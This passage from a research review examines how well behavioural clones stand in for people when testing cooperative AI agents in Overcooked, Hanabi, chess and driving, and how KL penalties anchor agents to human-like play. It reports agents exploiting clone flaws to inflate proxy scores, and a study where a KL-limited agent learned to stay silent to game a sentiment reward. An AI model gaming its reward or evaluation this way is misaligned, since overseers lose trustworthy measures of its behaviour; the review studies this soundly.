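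The full collection of 101,096 two-player games is about 60 times as large as the human clone's training set. If finesses are equally common in it, it contains about 25,000 plays after a colour hint to another card. Fukushima and Puphal say that the rare conventions might survive in clones trained on that much data. They couldn't check, because the stand-ins trained on the full collection aren't public and had also gone through further training after cloning. The plain clones from the same collection still scored zero in 11% to 18% of their two-player games, but it isn't possible to tell from a zero score whether a misread finesse caused it.

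## Comparisons with the people the models stand for

The Hanabi clone failed when paired with an unfamiliar partner, but people might have failed too. Finding out requires testing real players in the same situation. The chess studies didn't do this, but several research teams have tested their Overcooked agents with both clones and people.

### Sixty people and three agents

Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and assigned each person one agent to play with in all five kitchens. One kind of agent had trained with a copy of itself (self-play), another in a population of three agents, and the third with a clone. The researchers had also tested all three kinds with a second clone in place of a person.

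With the proxy, the clone-trained agent did much better than the other two agents. With people, it beat both in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall lead over each with people was statistically significant, but smaller than with the proxy.

The results from simulations and from games with people are only roughly comparable, because Carroll and colleagues improved the training settings after the user study and reran only the simulations. They also excluded 41 of at most 300 games because the person had mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the lead over the self-play agent just missed significance (p = .06).

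A clone might also be a useful training partner without being a good copy of people, because it acts more erratically than a self-play agent and so exposes its partner to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, partly because the population agent should also have met more variety, yet it had the same trouble with people as the self-play agent. This evidence is modest because the population had only three agents.

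They also used the clones, the self-play agents and the population agents to predict what people did in these games. The clones did far better than the other agents, which were often confident and wrong. Even in their worst predictions, the clones gave the person's actual action a probability of about 1%. Still, the paper says the clone had "much poorer predictive power" for real people than for the proxy.

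Some of that gap would exist without any distribution shift. The proxy has the same network design as the clone, uses the same 64 features and learned from the same pool of players, so it is bound to be easier to predict than a person. To isolate the effect of playing beside an AI, the researchers would have to compare the clone's loss in games between people and agents with its loss in games between people. They measured the former but didn't make the comparison.

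### People change beside a machine

The theory described earlier treats people's choices in a given position as fixed, so that only the positions can shift. Beside a machine, the choices can change as well. Suppose that in a blocked corridor 70% of people step aside for a human partner, but 90% do so for an agent that never gives way. A clone that copied the recordings perfectly would misplace 20% of its probability there, even if it had seen that corridor thousands of times. In general, for any one position:

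Clone's error beside an AI ≤ clone's error beside people + change in people's choices

Ordinary prediction tests estimate the first term on the right. More recordings of people playing with people can reduce that term but not the second.

Carroll and colleagues saw such changes within a single game. In the Cramped Room kitchen, the self-play and population agents always carried soup to the serving point by the same route, even when a person stood in the way. People learned the route and stayed out of the way. The clone can't learn this because it has no memory of what its partner did earlier.

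Other changes had little to do with the score. Participants knew that their partner was an AI, and Carroll and colleagues suspect that the uncooperative ones were trying to find out where it would fail. People also improve with practice. In a study of 80 people in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), scores rose over successive rounds. About half of the participants had described themselves as new to Overcooked.

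Before training their clones, Carroll and colleagues dropped the recordings of pairs who scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone. The clones therefore represent pairs who cooperated reasonably well, while a user study also includes people who cooperate less well.

If a clone predicts people poorly when they work with an AI, the clone may be extrapolating badly, or the people may be behaving differently because of the AI. In chess, too, a 1900-rated player who knows that Leela made the last move might trust the position more, or search longer for the idea behind the move, than if they had reached the same position alone.

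### Kitchens where the proxy misleads

Counter Circuit is a ring-shaped kitchen around a long counter. Good teams pass onions across the counter instead of carrying them around it. Carroll and colleagues called their clone a "very poor human model" in this kitchen and in one other, Forced Coordination. Two later studies found that clones gave inaccurate assessments of agents in Counter Circuit.

In the first, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, trained an agent with simulated partners that had hidden preferences, such as a liking for putting things on counters. They compared it with three agents whose training partners simply tried to score well. All four played with the 2019 clones and then with people, from a pool of 60 volunteers divided among five kitchens. In the table, each pair of scores covers the two starting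 positions:

| Kitchen | Preference-trained agent, with clones | Best rival, with clones | Result with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 300 / 217 | 292 / 204 | About level |
| Coordination Ring | 160 / 161 | 162 / 164 | About level |
| Counter Circuit | 107 / 107 | 109 / 111 | Preference-trained agent clearly better |

Tests with the clones showed an advantage in the kitchen where tests with people found none, and did not show the advantage that was found with people. In Counter Circuit, the preference-trained agent and its human partners passed more onions over the counter than the other teams.

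Yu and colleagues blame the clones' limited range. When they plotted whole games, the clones' games covered only a narrow part of the space that people's games covered. This can happen even if a clone's individual predictions are right. For example, suppose a kitchen offers two soups, and half of all players always cook onion soup while the other half always cook tomato. A clone without memory learns to choose each soup with 50% probability, which is correct for the population. But it would make eight soups of the same kind in a row less than 1% of the time, while every person would do so every time. An agent that is good at learning its partner's tastes would gain nothing from this skill when playing with the clone, so the proxy score would underrate the agent.

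Liang and colleagues found a proxy that overvalued an agent. They warn that an agent trained with a clone "can easily exploit this metric", meaning the score with a held-out clone. Their own agent trained with partners from a generative model, which can produce many different styles of play. They built the model from simulated games and then steered it towards human recordings. With the held-out clone, this agent ended up no better than a clone-trained agent in Counter Circuit. The average scores with people were:

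| Agent's training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Generated partners, steered towards human play | 91.1 | 93.1 |
| Simulated population, maximum-entropy method | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Simulated population, CoMeDi method | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| Clone of people | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Simulated population, fictitious co-play | 26.2 | 34.4 |

In Counter Circuit, the agent that had only matched the clone-trained agent when paired with the proxy beat it by 70% when paired with people. In Multi-strategy Counter, a harder version with tomatoes as well as onions, the two agents didn't differ significantly (p = .43), and the clone-trained agent comfortably beat all three agents trained with simulated populations. Training with a clone therefore has some value, and Liang and colleagues point out that earlier work had underrated it.

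Using a second clone for the test doesn't prevent this kind of exploitation. The two clones learn from different games, but they share a design, a set of features and a source of players, so they probably share many faults. Liang and colleagues didn't identify which faults their clone-trained agent relied on. One participant complained that the agent "didn't see the onions on the counter that I had placed". A single complaint is weak evidence, but ignoring the counter might not lower an agent's score in training if its partner rarely used it.

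### How well proxy scores track human scores

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* takes a more favourable view, stating that performance with the proxy "correlated well with real human-AI performance". It cites the 2019 Overcooked study for this claim and uses it to justify testing its own agents only with clones.

That study reports that the same agent, out of three, did best overall with both the proxy and people, but it doesn't report a correlation. If the human results had been unrelated to the proxy results, the winners would still have matched one time in three. The Boltzmann paper then relied on clones in three kitchens, including Forced Coordination, where Carroll and colleagues had found the clone to be a very poor model of people.

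A more recent Overcooked study provides somewhat better support. Zhang and colleagues tested six agents with clones made from the 2019 recordings and with 73 people recruited online. Each person played one game with every agent, in random order, in one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The agent with the highest average score with the clones across five kitchens also scored highest with people in both kitchens. It had trained with many partners in many computer-generated kitchens, but never in the test kitchens.

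A matching winner among six agents is stronger evidence than one among three. But none of these agents had trained with a clone, so none had a chance to learn to exploit one. The result suggests that clones can be used to compare agents fairly if the agents haven't trained with clones. Even that isn't guaranteed, because the agents that Yu and colleagues compared hadn't trained with clones either.

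Zhang and colleagues' winning agent also predicted people's movements at above-chance rates, despite having learned only from artificial partners. It was more accurate in games with higher scores, perhaps because skilled people are easier to predict. If clones are also more accurate in high-scoring games, a test that kept only those games would make them look more human-like than they are.

### Ranking partners and describing people

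These results make more sense once two uses of a proxy are kept apart. A researcher may want to know which of several agents works best with people, or may want to know what people would do. For the first use, the proxy's errors matter only if they differ between agents:

Agent's score with people = its score with the proxy + bᵢ

Here bᵢ is the proxy's error for agent i. If a clone plays so badly that every agent scores 30 points less with it than with people, b is 30 for all of them and the ranking is still correct. The ranking is wrong when the difference in b between two agents outweighs the difference in their proxy scores. In Counter Circuit, Liang and colleagues' two agents scored about the same with the proxy but 38 points apart with people, so nearly all of the real difference was in b.

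The studies suggest two reasons why b might vary. A clone-trained agent may depend on the clone's faults, which would inflate its proxy score. An agent with rigid habits loses points with a clone that can't adapt to it, but people learn to work around those habits. Carroll and colleagues think the clone-trained agent's lead shrank with people because its rivals had more to gain from people adapting to them.

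A partner that barely resembles a person can even rank agents more accurately than a clone does. Yu and colleagues wrote simple scripts for partners with one fixed habit. In Counter Circuit, the preference-trained agent scored 107.5 points with a script that kept putting onions on counters, and its best rival scored 88.9. Unlike the clones' ranking, this one matched the human results. The scripts were less reliable elsewhere. In Asymmetric Advantages, a 42-point lead with one script disappeared with people. Yu and colleagues had also designed the scripts to express strong preferences, which their agent had been trained to handle.

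*Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* extends the use of scripted situations. The researchers first tried human partners, but people differed so much that a clear result would have required a huge sample. Instead, they wrote tests in which the right response is obvious to a person, such as taking over the work when a partner stops moving. No agent they trained by reinforcement learning passed more than 65% of these tests. Starting training from more varied situations improved the agents' test results but lowered their average reward, the usual measure. Average scores can hide rare failures here too, and a small user study can miss them because few of its games will contain any given rare situation.

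Measuring synergy in a chess team requires a more faithful proxy for human players than ranking partners does. Maia's errors would cancel only if it misrepresented people by the same amount when playing in a team as when playing alone, and it is uncertain whether it does.

### Learned models against theories of the person

A clone learns what people did but not why they did it. The alternative is to assume that people pursue a goal, estimate that goal from their behaviour, and predict that they will keep pursuing it when the situation changes. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, compared the two approaches in a simulated driving task.

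A robot car in the middle lane is approaching two trucks that block the middle and right lanes, with a simulated driver behind it in either the middle or the left lane. The robot does best by moving into the left lane ahead of the driver, who will make room, so it has to predict how the driver will react to its own manoeuvre. The theory-based model assumed that the driver weighs factors such as progress, distance from other cars and staying in lane, and it estimated the weights from data. The learned model was a neural network that predicted the driver's next moves directly.

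The theory-based model needed the least data. The network didn't improve when it learned from a fixed set of recordings of any size, and it improved little when the robot kept collecting new data from its own driving. If the network wrongly predicts that the driver won't give way, the robot may never pull out, and so never collect data on the driver making room. The network improved only when the researchers added examples from a robot that already drove in the best way.

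The first comparison favoured the theory, because the simulated driver followed it exactly. When Swamy and colleagues made the driver depart from the theory, the theory-based model still led to useful plans, and it transferred better to a new situation. But its predictions weren't necessarily more accurate than the network's. Some of its mistakes happened to suit a robot that planned only a few steps ahead. In an earlier version of the task, almost any prediction had led to the right plan. A model can therefore be useful for choosing actions even when it describes people wrongly, just as a proxy can rank agents correctly for the wrong reasons. The study included no real drivers, so it can't show which kind of model is closer to people.

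*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* tests a theory on real players, using the recorded Overcooked games between people. The theory treats a person as choosing a whole way of playing, π, with a probability that rises with its expected score J(π):

p(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

In the model, the parameter β sets how strongly people favour better ways of playing. As a game goes on, the model gives more weight to the ways of playing that fit what the person has done so far. If someone keeps taking a longer route, for example, it becomes more likely to predict that route. The Boltzmann paper reports that this model predicted people nearly as well as a clone did, without training on any human games beforehand. A simpler model, in which people make independent mistakes at each step, predicted them no better than guessing.

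This theory assumes that a person's tastes persist, so it accounts for the soup example that a clone without memory gets wrong. It might also work better with an unfamiliar partner, since the goal of serving soup stays the same. The recorded games can't show whether it does, because both players were people.

### Language models as simulated participants

Researchers also use language models in place of people in surveys and experiments. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, rebuilt 12 published experiments and ran them on ten language models. One experiment tests whether people prefer a sure option when a choice is described in terms of gains, and a gamble when the same choice is described in terms of losses. The researchers tried four ways of setting up the simulated participants, from no description to a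 detailed life story, and ran 6,588 simulated participants for each combination of model and set-up.

They scored two kinds of agreement with the human results. The first is the probability that the simulated and human data support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists and in which direction. For a directional effect, it is:

Agreement = h₊a₊ + h₋a₋ + h₀a₀

The h terms are the probabilities of a positive effect, a negative effect and no effect given the human data, and the a terms are the same probabilities given the simulated data. If the simulated data made all three equally likely, the agreement would be one third. The second score compares effect sizes. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the simulated sizes are no closer to the human ones than unrelated numbers would be.

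Across the 40 combinations, the first score ranged from 0.36 to 0.59 and the second from −0.01 to 0.29. The models were evidently better at predicting the direction of an effect than its size. Similarly, some proxies rank agents correctly but misstate their scores. Many of the models were small, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano, so stronger models may do better.

More detail about the participants didn't reliably help. Giving Gemini 3 Flash a life story raised its agreement from 0.50 to 0.67 on experiments about individual judgement but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.20 on games of strategy. A researcher who tuned the description on the first group of experiments would have made the model a worse stand-in for people in the second.

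The study doesn't separate familiar experiments from unfamiliar ones, so it can't measure drift. If anything, the choice of experiments should have helped the models. Many are classics, the oldest from 1946, and the models' training text probably describes their results many times.

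## Attempts to keep a clone human-like beyond its data

Researchers have tried to improve how clones behave in situations their recordings don't cover. One approach collects more human choices from those situations. Others reward success, through search or further training, and penalize the improved player for deviating from the original clone, which serves as an anchor policy.

### Asking people about the positions the clone reaches

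DAgger, the method that Ross and colleagues proposed, collects the missing data in rounds:

1. Record people playing and train a clone on their choices.
2. Let the clone play, and save the positions it reaches.
3. Ask people what they would do in those positions.
4. Add their answers to all the earlier data, train a new clone on everything, and return to step 2.

In early rounds, people can make some of the moves so that a weak clone doesn't fill the data with positions a better one would never reach. After the last round, the researcher keeps the clone that does best on a validation test.

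Suppose the best single model has an error rate of ε on all the collected data. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to the game length T, at least one of the clones has an error rate close to ε in the positions it reaches itself. Its expected number of mismatches is about Tε plus a constant, while the upper bound for plain cloning is T²ε. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which deep networks such as Maia don't generally have. The error rate ε may also be higher than the rate on human games, because one model has to fit more kinds of positions.

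Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game, with a person supplying the correct steering. A plain clone kept falling off the track however many laps it learned from, because the laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger and about 1,000 labelled images per round, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the plain clone often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger fixed this too, but it used 5,000 labels per round for 20 rounds, and the expert was a planning program that could easily supply that many.

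Human answers take longer to collect. Twenty rounds of 1,000 chess positions, at ten seconds each, would take 1900-rated players about 56 hours in total. That is feasible, but it yields only one move per position, which isn't enough to estimate a 60/30/10 split between moves. The guarantee also applies only to the partner and opponent used in the rounds. A stronger version of Leela could lead the clone to new positions, which would require new human answers.

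### Search with a human anchor

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, leave the clone unchanged and add search. Their method, piKL, chooses action a with a probability that depends on both human habit and expected success:

P(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

Here τ(a) is the clone's probability for the action, Q(a) is the result that the search expects from it, and λ sets the strength of the anchor. A large λ keeps play close to the clone, and a small one favours the actions with the best expected results. Suppose the clone gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 60/30/10, and the search values them at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5:

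| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone alone | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| With search, λ = 1 | 53% | 36% | 12% |
| With search, λ = 0.1 | 7% | 70% | 23% |

For λ = 0.1, the weights before rescaling are 0.6 × e² = 4.4, 0.3 × e⁵ = 44.5 and 0.1 × e⁵ = 14.8. B is three times as likely as C at any λ because the two moves have the same value. The anchor therefore sets the relative probabilities of equally good moves, while the values shift probability from worse moves to better ones.

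If people really play 60/30/10, search makes the clone less accurate, misplacing 7% of the probability at λ = 1 and 53% at λ = 0.1. Search can help only if the clone underestimates how often people find the better moves. Jacob and colleagues had reason to think it did, because Maia 1900 seemed to play well below the level of the people it imitated, except in the fastest games, where people have little time to plan.

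In chess, they used a standard tree search that makes a similar trade-off, with Maia supplying both the move probabilities and the values. They tested several settings on recorded human games:

| Players | Maia alone | Best search setting | Weakest anchor tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |

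The original Maia paper found that search made predictions worse, but its search used a standard engine's settings. With a stronger anchor, search improved the predictions slightly, and more so for stronger players. With some settings, Maia with search won over 90% of games against Maia alone and still predicted human moves better. After a correction to the search's probabilities, the cross-entropy loss improved too, so the gain wasn't limited to the top move.

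In Hanabi, the anchor mattered much more. Search without it matched only 25.3% of human actions, compared with 63.6% for the clone alone. Search with the anchor at λ = 2 matched 62.4%, and the average score in games between two copies rose from 8.8 to 21.6.

Jacob and colleagues also proved a limit on how far a version of piKL for simultaneous-move games can move from its anchor. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities, p and q, are identical:

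D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σₐ p(a) · log(p(a) / q(a))

In the long run, the divergence of piKL's choices from the clone's is at most D/λ, where D is an upper bound on the rewards. This bound keeps piKL close to people only if the clone is close to them.

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) extended the approach and tested it with real Hanabi players in two large experiments. The extended method did better than the common method of training an agent to play with a plain clone. This is good evidence that it produces useful partners for people, but a useful partner doesn't have to act like a person. The main limitation, according to the paper, is that the anchor needs a large amount of human data.

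### Further training with a penalty

Dizdarević and colleagues used reinforcement learning to repair their Hanabi clones, which often scored zero. Their method, HDR-IPPO, starts with a copy of the clone's network. The copy plays with itself, and training makes actions that lead to higher scores more likely. A penalty for departing from the original clone limits the changes. With w as the weight of the penalty, the training minimises:

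Loss = (1 − w) · L_IPPO + w · D_KL(clone ‖ agent)

L_IPPO is the loss of a standard reinforcement learning method, independent proximal policy optimisation, and reflects only the game score. The training program calculates the KL penalty in the situations that the agent reaches during its own games. For the four agents that became the benchmark's human proxies, w was between 0.1 and 0.3:

| Proxy | Zero scores, clone | Zero scores, proxy | Human actions matched | Change from clone |
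|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, first | 11.4% | 0.10% | 63% | −3 points |
| Two players, second | 17.7% | 0.04% | 63% | −8 points |
| Three players, first | 75.8% | 0.34% | 43% | −8 points |
| Three players, second | 66.0% | 0.20% | 44% | not reported |

The collapses almost disappeared, but accuracy on held-out human games fell moderately. Dizdarević and colleagues also compared the proxies' behaviour with the human records on two measures. The first was how much players knew about the cards they played, on a scale from 0 to 1. In two-player games, this was 0.44 for people, and 0.43 and 0.44 for the proxies. The second was how often players gave a hint when they could, which was 47% for people, and 45% and 48% for the proxies. The three-player figures were also within 3 points of the human ones.

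A further experiment, which varied the penalty weight for a two-player agent, shows how little the zero-score rate indicates about human likeness:

| Penalty weight w | Human actions matched | Zero scores in 5,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 0 |
| 0.08 | 57.1% | 0 |
| 0.20 | 63.4% | 0 |
| 0.30 | 65.6% | 3 |
| 0.70 | 66.8% | 113 |

The clone matched 67.4% of human actions. Without a penalty, the agent never scored zero, but it matched less than half as many human actions as the clone and coordinated badly with the clone. The penalty preserved human conventions that reinforcement learning would otherwise have replaced.

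The evidence that the proxies are human-like comes from human games and the clones. Besides the tests above, Dizdarević and colleagues paired the proxies with the clones and found that they usually cooperated well. They also reviewed each move in one game between proxies and judged that 88% followed the site's conventions. None of these tests compares a proxy with people in the situations where the clones had collapsed. The two behaviour measures are also averages, so a proxy could give the right number of hints at the wrong times. Dizdarević and colleagues write that the "ultimate validation" requires people to play with the proxies, and that researchers should compare those games with games between people.

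### Competence without evidence of likeness

Search and reinforcement learning add information about which actions succeed, but no new information about people. This matters most where the clone's predictions are uninformative. If the clone gives every move the same probability, τ(a) cancels out of the piKL formula and only the values determine the prediction. Jacob and colleagues note that piKL then becomes a version of quantal response, an economic model in which people choose worse actions less often. That may be a reasonable theory of people, but it makes no use of the human records.

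Suppose that in some unusual position people play A, B and C 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, but the clone gives each move a third. The values are the same as before, and λ is 0.1:

| | A / B / C | Average value | Misplaced probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 / 30 / 10 | 0.32 | – |
| Clone alone | 33 / 33 / 33 | 0.40 | 27% |
| Clone with search | 2 / 49 / 49 | 0.49 | 58% |

Search makes the clone stronger but less human-like. If people instead played the three moves 5%, 50% and 45% of the time, the same search would reduce the misplaced probability from 28% to 4%. The clone with search plays identically in both cases, so finding out which case is real requires data on human choices in that position, not evidence that the clone plays well.

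The clone may also be confidently wrong, and a strong anchor then preserves its mistake. The values can become unreliable too in unfamiliar positions. In Hanabi, Jacob and colleagues suspected that their search's guesses about hidden cards got worse as a weaker anchor let play move further from the clone's usual games.

The direction of the KL penalty matters too. HDR-IPPO uses D_KL(clone ‖ agent), which strongly penalizes an agent for dropping the clone's habits but penalizes it much less for adding new ones. Suppose the clone gives a fourth move, D, a probability of zero, and the agent plays D half the time and every other move half as often as the clone does. The HDR-IPPO penalty is then only log 2, or 0.69, while D_KL(agent ‖ clone) is infinite.

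Dizdarević and colleagues' results with less data suggest that a penalty can't replace missing human examples. They applied HDR-IPPO to a clone trained on 1,000 two-player games. When paired with the benchmark's proxies, the clone averaged 2.12 points and the retrained agent averaged 12.76. The proxies, whose anchors came from about a hundred times as many games, averaged 22.76 with each other.

### When an ideal imitator still leaves room

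Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a penalty can fail even when the anchor is an ideal imitator. Their imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave. It gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs and updates the weights as data arrive. The argument has four steps:

1. In a new situation, the imitator can't rule out some actions that people would never take, because it has no relevant data.
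2. A reward-seeking agent can make those actions much more likely without a large penalty.
3. A plan that earns nearly the maximum reward often has a short description, such as "search for whatever scores best".
4. The imitator favours short descriptions, so it is especially reluctant to rule out such a plan.

The proof pairs each hypothesis about people with a twin that predicts the same actions until an unprecedented event, then predicts a plan that earns nearly the maximum reward. Data from before the event can't distinguish the two. If the twin's program is 10 bits longer, the imitator gives it at least 1/1,024 of the original's weight. An agent can then follow the plan after the event with a total penalty of about 10 bits, however long it continues. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, which happens extremely slowly.

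Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument by having the language model Mixtral simulate a conversation between a teacher and a student. They trained an agent to write the teacher's lines and rewarded it more when the student's replies sounded positive. They also limited the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation. With a limit of 20 nats (natural-log units), the agent learned to say nothing, since an empty reply from the student still earned a neutral score. The first silences used much of the 20 nats, but later ones used little because Mixtral had begun to predict them. At 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently.

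With a budget of 10 nats, the agent can settle on behaviour to which Mixtral gives a probability of roughly 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering students with silence. The agent therefore stayed closer to Mixtral than to the people whose text Mixtral had learned from. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 chose the original model's teacher over the 10-nat agent's about 85% of the time.

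The theorem uses an idealised imitator that no computer can run, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment didn't test the third step. There is also reason to expect a weaker effect in some chess clones, because the low penalty for continuing unusual behaviour depends on the imitator adjusting its predictions to the agent's past actions. Maia-2 predicts from the current position alone, so an agent anchored to it would incur a separate penalty for each unusual move. But each penalty would still be small where Maia-2's predictions were nearly uniform.

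Cohen and colleagues' own remedy, introduced in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), is an imitator that queries a person when its hypotheses disagree. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it. Suppose one hypothesis gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and another gives them 10%, 30% and 60%. The imitator takes the moves with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 10%, and queries a person the other 50% of the time. As long as the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than people do. An agent kept within a given KL divergence of the imitator is therefore within the same KL divergence of people.

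The agent's penalty is the reversed form, D_KL(agent ‖ imitator), so it can't take actions that people would never take. Within the penalty limit, it can still choose ordinary actions more or less often than people do. Like DAgger, the imitator relies on people for answers where the data are insufficient. These requests for help must become rare over time, but no one has found a practical way to build this imitator.

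### Driving with thirty minutes of human data

Driving studies measure likeness more directly by comparing an agent's path with the path a person took. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained a clone on 30 minutes of recorded driving. The clone matched 97% to 99% of the recorded actions but reached its destination only about half the time in simulation. They then trained agents by self-play with a small penalty for acting differently from the clone.

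The penalty reduced agents' average deviation from the human path from 1.32 to 0.54, and agents reached their destinations only 1% less often. This comparison used the 200 traffic scenes from training, and every agent knew where the human driver had ended up. The result is evidence that an anchor can make a competent agent more human-like, but the comparison covered only scenes that people had driven through.

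The agents also did not copy many of the bad actions in the data. Replaying the recorded human actions took cars off the road over 12% of the time, compared with 2% to 4% for the agents. Cornelisse and Vinitsky present this as an advantage, and it is one if the bad actions come from noisy measurements. But if some are human errors, removing them makes the agent less human-like, even though it drives better.

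Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, scaled the method up to about 60 years of simulated driving and varied the amount of human data. The test car drove among replays of recorded traffic:

| Human driving data | Collisions caused by the agent |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% |
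| 30 hours | 0.8% |

Most of the benefit came from the first half hour. A small sample may be enough to teach broad conventions that apply almost everywhere, such as waiting for others to pass, but it wouldn't teach a rare habit like the Hanabi finesse, which hardly appears in it.

Cornelisse and colleagues also report gains in a standard measure of realism. But the recorded drivers can't react to the test car, so if the car does something unusual, the replay doesn't show how a person would have responded. The penalty also applies in situations the agent itself reaches, including those where a clone trained on 30 minutes of data may have little basis for its predictions.

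### Using good play to predict people

One reply to the objection is that people try to succeed, so success does carry information about them. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, assume that people usually act closer to optimally than at random. They first train a network by self-play in many Overcooked kitchens, then retrain it on human recordings, so it only has to learn from the human data how people fall short of good play. In tests with simulated users, these clones needed much less human data than ordinary clones and coped better with unseen kitchens. But where the recordings provide little correction, the clone will tend to keep the skill it learned in self-play, whether or not people have it.

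Some evidence from chess supports this reply. Jacob and colleagues found that search improved Maia's predictions most for players rated above its training band, so the value estimates helped it extrapolate to stronger people. For players rated 1100, the gain was only 0.2 points. Zhang and colleagues' search for Allie, which also used only human-trained predictions, barely changed its overall accuracy.

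*Matilda* (2026) uses engine search but partly avoids the objection. It takes Maia-3's 16 most probable moves, adds Stockfish's evaluation of each, and trains a small network to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. The network is trained only to predict the moves people played, so a good evaluation raises a move's probability only to the extent that evaluations helped predict human choices in training. In blitz games by players rated above 3000, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. For players rated 2800 and above, the gain was largest where Maia-3's most probable move was a tactical mistake that the player avoided.

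Between 2500 and 2800, the prediction loss improved by less than 1%. Most of these players' positions came from blitz games and had no Stockfish evaluations, so the small improvement doesn't show that engine evaluations are useless for predicting their moves. Below 2500, *Matilda* uses no engine evaluations and predicts about as well as Maia-3. All its test positions came from human games, so the network learned how much weight to give Stockfish's evaluations in positions that people reach. A 1900-rated player partnered with Leela might find the engine's best move less often in the positions Leela creates, and the network would have no examples to learn this from.

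## A test that could settle the question

Finding out whether a clone stays human-like in team positions requires human moves from those positions. The protocol below is a proposal for collecting and using them, not a completed study. It combines methods that researchers have mostly used separately:

1. Draw one set of positions from team games and another from human games that the clone never trained on. Shoresh and Loewenstein have published their code, data and models, which could supply the team games.
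2. Match the two sets on move number, material and engine evaluation.
3. Ask several people with the rating that the clone imitates to choose a move in each position, without telling them which set it comes from.
4. Record the clone's probability for every legal move in the same positions.
5. Measure the mismatch between people's choices and the clone's probabilities, and compare the two sets.

Matching makes it less likely that one set is simply harder to predict. The sets should also match on the gap between the best and second-best moves, since McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that every model does better when one move stands out. Some team positions will have no counterpart in human games. These probably include the most unusual positions, so researchers should still show them to people and report the results separately.

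Choosing a move in an isolated position differs somewhat from playing a game. Many people already choose moves in the same positions when they solve Lichess puzzles, but they know there is a strong move to find. People also play worse when they are short of time. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) found that people lost an average of 60 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) per move when over half their time remained, and 136 when less than 5% did. Test players should therefore have a clock like those in the clone's training games.

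The positions from human games provide a check on the artificial setting, because each comes with the move the original player chose. If test players agree with that move about as often as they agree with each other, the setting probably hasn't changed their play much.

### Why raw accuracy misleads

If people split 60/30/10 among three moves, no model can predict more than 60% of their choices. If they split 40/30/30, the limit is 40%. A clone's accuracy could therefore fall by 20 points from one set of positions to the other even if it copied people perfectly in both.

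A clone's move-matching accuracy can also rise while its play becomes less human-like. Dziwniel and Lu trained two versions of a model similar to Maia-3, one with clock information and one without. The version without it matched 54.2% of players' moves when they had plenty of time and 56.6% when they had almost none. Yet in severe time trouble, its moves were on average 14.9 centipawns better than people's. It blundered in 9.5% of those positions, compared with 11.6% for people and 11.4% for the version with clock information.

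Two measures allow for the unpredictability of people's choices:

Distance from ceiling = highest possible accuracy − clone's accuracy

Excess log loss = clone's log loss − entropy of people's choices

Entropy is the log loss that a perfect copy would have, so the excess is zero only if the clone's probabilities are exactly right. The two measures can disagree:

| People's choices | Clone's probabilities | Accuracy | Ceiling | Log loss | Entropy | Excess |
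|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 60 / 30 / 10 | 60% | 60% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 40 / 30 / 30 | 40 / 30 / 30 | 40% | 40% | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0 |
| 40 / 30 / 30 | 60 / 30 / 10 | 40% | 40% | 1.26 | 1.09 | 0.17 |
| 40 / 30 / 30 | 30 / 40 / 30 | 30% | 40% | 1.12 | 1.09 | 0.03 |

When people split 40/30/30 among three moves, the clone that gives 60/30/10 reaches the accuracy ceiling, although it misplaces 20% of its probability. The clone that gives 30/40/30 misplaces only 10% but scores 10 points below the ceiling. Excess log loss is the better main measure because it correctly ranks the second clone as closer to people.

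Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, use the ceiling to calculate how much of the predictable part of people's behaviour a model captures:

Completeness = (naive rule's error − model's error) / (naive rule's error − lowest possible error)

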